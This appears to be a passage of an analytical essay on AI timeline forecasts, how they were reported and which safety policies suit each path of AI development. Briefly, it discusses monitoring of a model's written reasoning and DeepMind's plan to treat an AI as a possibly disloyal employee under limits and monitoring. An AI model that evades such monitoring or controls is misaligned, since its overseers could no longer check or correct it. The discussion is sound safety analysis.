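Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, complained about the coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The Guardian, which first ran the story, had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a result from the group's new model that used Lifland's assumptions instead of Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, while his most likely year had moved only from 2027 to 2028. Anyone who compares his old most likely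 year, 2027, with his new median, 2030, will think he changed his mind more than he did.

A better version, using the probabilities that Ord read from Kokotajlo's published forecast, would be:

Daniel Kokotajlo now gives even odds that AI will match top experts at virtually all mental work by the end of 2030. His previous date was 2028. He puts the chance at 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. He has changed his estimate of when such AI will arrive, not of how dangerous it would be.

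The reporter would also have to ask him how likely a catastrophe is if such AI arrives, and how likely that AI is to be a language model. If the forecaster in the worked example saw a clear stall, the reporter's headline would be "Forecaster halves estimate of AI risk by 2032 but barely changes it for the century".

### Which measures work on which route

Many proposals for making AI safer assume something about how companies will build it. A compute threshold, for example, applies extra rules to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation.

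| Measure | Language models | Successor that needs a large data centre | Successor that needs little hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Work | Work | Miss it |
| Limits on large training runs | Delay it | Delay it, but may speed up the research first | May speed it up |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Works while the text reflects the model's thinking | Works only if it reasons in words | Works only if it reasons in words |
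| Keeping key ideas unpublished | Delays it a little | Delays it | Delays it |
| General institutional capacity | Helps | Helps | Helps, but officials may get less warning |

The first two rows depend on how much hardware the AI needs, not on whether it is a language model. A dangerous language model trained with little compute would also fall below a compute threshold. A commenter under *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* similarly argued that the right measures depend on exactly why current models fall short, and that "LLMs vs not LLMs" is too coarse a division.

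For someone unsure which approach AI development will take, the safest choice is to build general institutional capacity, such as officials who can assess an unfamiliar system, a duty to report incidents, and the legal power to act on what they learn. The AI Futures Project's proposal for delaying superintelligence to 2040 is partly of this kind. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal would slow research, force companies to be more open, and spread power among more companies and countries. None of those aims refers to the size of a training run, although the officials enforcing them would still have to find out who was building what.

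The value of some measures also depends on the date. Ord's example is American export controls on AI chips, which may hold China back for a few years but also give it a reason to build its own chip industry. By 2035, China would have had thirteen years to improve at making chips.

### Whether to limit large training runs

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in "giant AI experiments". Byrnes thought a pause was probably good if dangerous AI would closely resemble the language models of the time, maybe good if it would be less closely related to them, and "probably counterproductive" otherwise. He objected that limits on scaling would speed up work on the algorithms that a successor needs.

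Suppose a pause gave safety researchers enough time to lower the risk from language models from 0.2 to 0.15, but brought a successor sooner and so raised its risk from 0.2 to 0.25. With the example's present weights, the pause would lower the century risk from 0.18 to 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.165. After a clear stall, the weights would be 0.2 and 0.6, and the same pause would raise the century risk from 0.16 to 0.18. On these inputs, a pause helps only while language models are the more likely route. A pause might also let a successor arrive first in some futures where language models would otherwise have come first. Moving 0.1 of the present weight from language models to a successor to account for this gives a century risk of 0.175, so the pause would still help slightly today.

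Byrnes probably overstates the harm. Developing better algorithms also takes computing power. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasting model to reflect that developers have to train a new AI system before they can benefit from a software improvement, and the change made very fast takeoffs less likely in their forecast. A limit on training would therefore slow some algorithmic progress too, though hardly at all for a system that trains on one graphics card. Language models also do a good deal of AI research now, which they didn't in 2023, so the people looking for a successor to them would have weaker tools if a pause kept companies from getting better ones.

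Byrnes proposed persuading researchers to stop publishing ideas that could lead to dangerous AI, and persuading their managers to stop basing pay and promotion on publications. He pointed out that companies in other industries, such as SpaceX, publish far less. He expected this to gain little time. Publishing less would also make a successor harder for outsiders to anticipate, so it conflicts with the openness that other proposals rely on.

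### A safety plan that states its assumption

Google DeepMind's safety plan is unusually clear that it depends on one approach. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list five assumptions. The first is that the current paradigm will continue to lead for the foreseeable future. They give two practical reasons for planning on this basis. Powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so they want measures that developers can add quickly to existing systems. Designing such measures also requires some idea of what the AI will be like.

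They define the paradigm broadly as using learning and search to take advantage of more computation and data, along with better algorithms. Their examples include both language models and game-playing programs that use search. A successor resembling MuZero might therefore count as a continuation of the paradigm. This breadth makes the assumption that the paradigm will continue more likely to be true, but less informative about whether a particular safety method will work.

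Shah and colleagues consider two ways the assumption could fail. If progress slows drastically, they expect their plan to fail "relatively gracefully", because AI would not become capable enough to cause the worst harms. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" and they would have to rethink their approach.

A stall in the current paradigm would make a change of paradigm more likely. DeepMind argues against such a change partly because companies have little incentive to fund alternatives while the current paradigm keeps delivering, and that argument would no longer hold after a stall. The failure would stay graceful only until somebody found a successor, which in the worked example accounts for three quarters of the century risk that remains after a clear stall. Zvi, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, accepted the assumption that the current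 paradigm will continue and found the case for it convincing, but thought DeepMind should be less sure of it.

The plan's second line of defence would carry over because it doesn't depend on the AI's design. It treats the AI as an employee who may be disloyal, and limits and monitors what it can reach. The defences against misuse are more fragile, because they depend on dangerous abilities appearing first in models built by a few large developers. If criminals could rebuild the system, restricting access to the original would achieve little. The plan also postpones work on the possibility that an AI's goals will change as it learns on the job, because the models of 2025 learned too little in use for this to be a serious danger. Byrnes expects a successor to learn this way, so that work would have to come first.

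### How much effort near dates deserve

The best way to divide effort between early and late arrival depends on how likely each scenario is and how much good the effort does if that scenario happens. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher describes as a rough research note, calls the second factor leverage. If each doubling of effort on a scenario helps about as much as the last, the best share of effort for it is proportional to its probability multiplied by its leverage.

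The worked example gives a 52.5% chance of arrival by 2032 and a 37.5% chance later in the century. By probability alone, 58% of the effort should go to the near dates. If effort there does three times as much good as effort on the later dates, the share rises to 81%. After a clear stall, the chances would be 25% and 55%. The near dates would then get 31% of the effort by probability alone, but still 58% if effort there does three times as much good.

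Work aimed at near dates may have more leverage. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, and the danger will probably be greater because nobody will be ready. A commenter under Ord's essay added that it is easier to plan for a world much like today's, and thought that work aimed at near dates usually stays useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI comes soon.

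Other considerations favour focusing on later dates. The effective altruism community, which funds much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply its resources by 2.6 to 9.3, which could cancel a threefold advantage. Forethought also estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because an early arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Work on the early scenario would therefore have to remove about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much takeover risk to be equally worthwhile. Forethought finds it plausible that work by experienced researchers who can start immediately would do so, but thinks donors generally do more good if arrival is somewhat later, because new projects need time before they can spend much money.

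Whether early arrival is more dangerous also depends partly on the approach. AI that arrives soon will probably be a language model, and Forethought notes that language models may be unusually safe because they learn about human values from human text. A forecaster who expects the approach that replaces language models to be more dangerous can't assume that early arrival is riskier.

Ord suspects that people working on AI risk are betting on early arrival, not just hedging against it. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, so a book keeps 80% of its value. The worked example gives a 44% chance of arrival within five years, so the book would keep 56%. Even that loss would not rule out a project that is twice as good as the alternative. One of Ord's readers disagreed about the hedging because he had seen almost no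 research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon.

If someone's work would have three times the effect should advanced AI arrive by 2030, she has a reason to spend more time on that case. But this doesn't make arrival by 2030 any more likely, so it shouldn't change her forecast, and it doesn't justify giving up every slower project.

### The weights people state and the weights they act on

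In 2023 Byrnes noticed that some safety researchers, when asked, gave a probability of 50% or more to transformative AI coming from outside the current approach. Yet everything they said and did seemed to assume that it would come from language models, often just from making them bigger. He suggested that they might be focusing on the language-model scenario because it is more urgent and easier to work on or, less charitably, that they didn't really believe the probabilities they gave.

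A forecaster can test the charitable explanation by calculating the leverage it needs. If she gives language models a probability *w* and a share *s* of her effort, she is acting as if effort on them does

(*s*/(1 − *s*)) × ((1 − *w*)/*w*)

times as much good as effort on the alternatives. With *w* at 50% and *s* at 95%, the answer is 19. With all her effort on language models, no finite leverage is enough. She might be able to defend a leverage of three, but 19 would need a much better argument than urgency.

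This test suits a funder or a whole field better than one person. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney argues that people with the same beliefs should specialise according to their position. Staff at leading AI companies and senior officials should concentrate on very early arrival, and high-school students on later dates. He suggests measuring how the safety community divides its effort. Until someone does, Byrnes's observation remains one well-placed person's impression.

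A sceptical commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained of a similar mismatch. People defend action on AI by saying that even a 10% or 25% risk is too high, the commenter said, but then abandon artistic projects or move money away from hungry children as though the outcome were certain. Another commenter replied that these may be different people, and that someone who puts the risk at 90% can reasonably argue from 10% if 10% is enough to justify the policy. That reply is fair, but outsiders can't tell whether it applies unless people publish the probability they act on.

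### What a wrong date costs

In December 2025, after GPT-5's poor reception, MIT Technology Review published interviews with people worried about AI, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Toner and Kokotajlo. Obsolete reports that they saw talk of an AI bubble as only a minor setback. Many were relieved that AGI seemed further away. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. But they had also lost influence. Kokotajlo thought AI policy was getting worse, and others feared that Washington was overreacting to a short-term disappointment.

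The relief now looks premature. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that the forecasting site Metaculus moved its date for AGI from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. Then progress sped up, and by November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The people interviewed were right not to treat one weak launch as conclusive. But the acceleration is evidence about when AGI might arrive, so it doesn't show that they were right about the danger.

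Gary Marcus makes the opposite complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026). He argues that warnings of imminent AGI gave the AI companies free publicity, made them rich and powerful, and persuaded the American government that language models were vital to the nation. He fears that nobody will listen when real AGI comes. He drafted much of the argument in summer 2025, when he wrote that dates two or three years away didn't "pass the sniff test" and that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting scientists at anything but menial work. The second claim is now out of date, because language models do a good deal of AI research.

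Marcus's charge about the effects of the warnings could hold even if the dates were right, because an accurate warning that a powerful technology is close can also start a race to build it. He doesn't try to separate the influence of the warnings from that of the products, though, and companies whose revenue was growing several-fold a year would have attracted investors and governments anyway. The charge is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect was.

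The drawback of naming a year is easier to see. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) mocked Kokotajlo for saying that his group's dates were already later than 2027 when it published *AI 2027*. A member of the group explained in a comment on Ord's essay that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. Another commenter defended the choice by comparing it to a project that adds up to four months when planned step by step but six once the planner allows for delays. A third worried that if 2027 passes quietly, the public will remember only that the forecasters were wrong.

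When Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, so by his own estimate anyone who quoted only that year had a 73% chance of seeming wrong. *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) argues that dates are a poor way to persuade people because they cause panic and invite quibbles about the forecast. But officials need some idea of how long they have, so leaving dates out altogether would be a mistake. Much of the case for preparing doesn't depend on an early date. Marcus, who rejects early dates, also wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and writes that even ten to twenty years is "not a lot".
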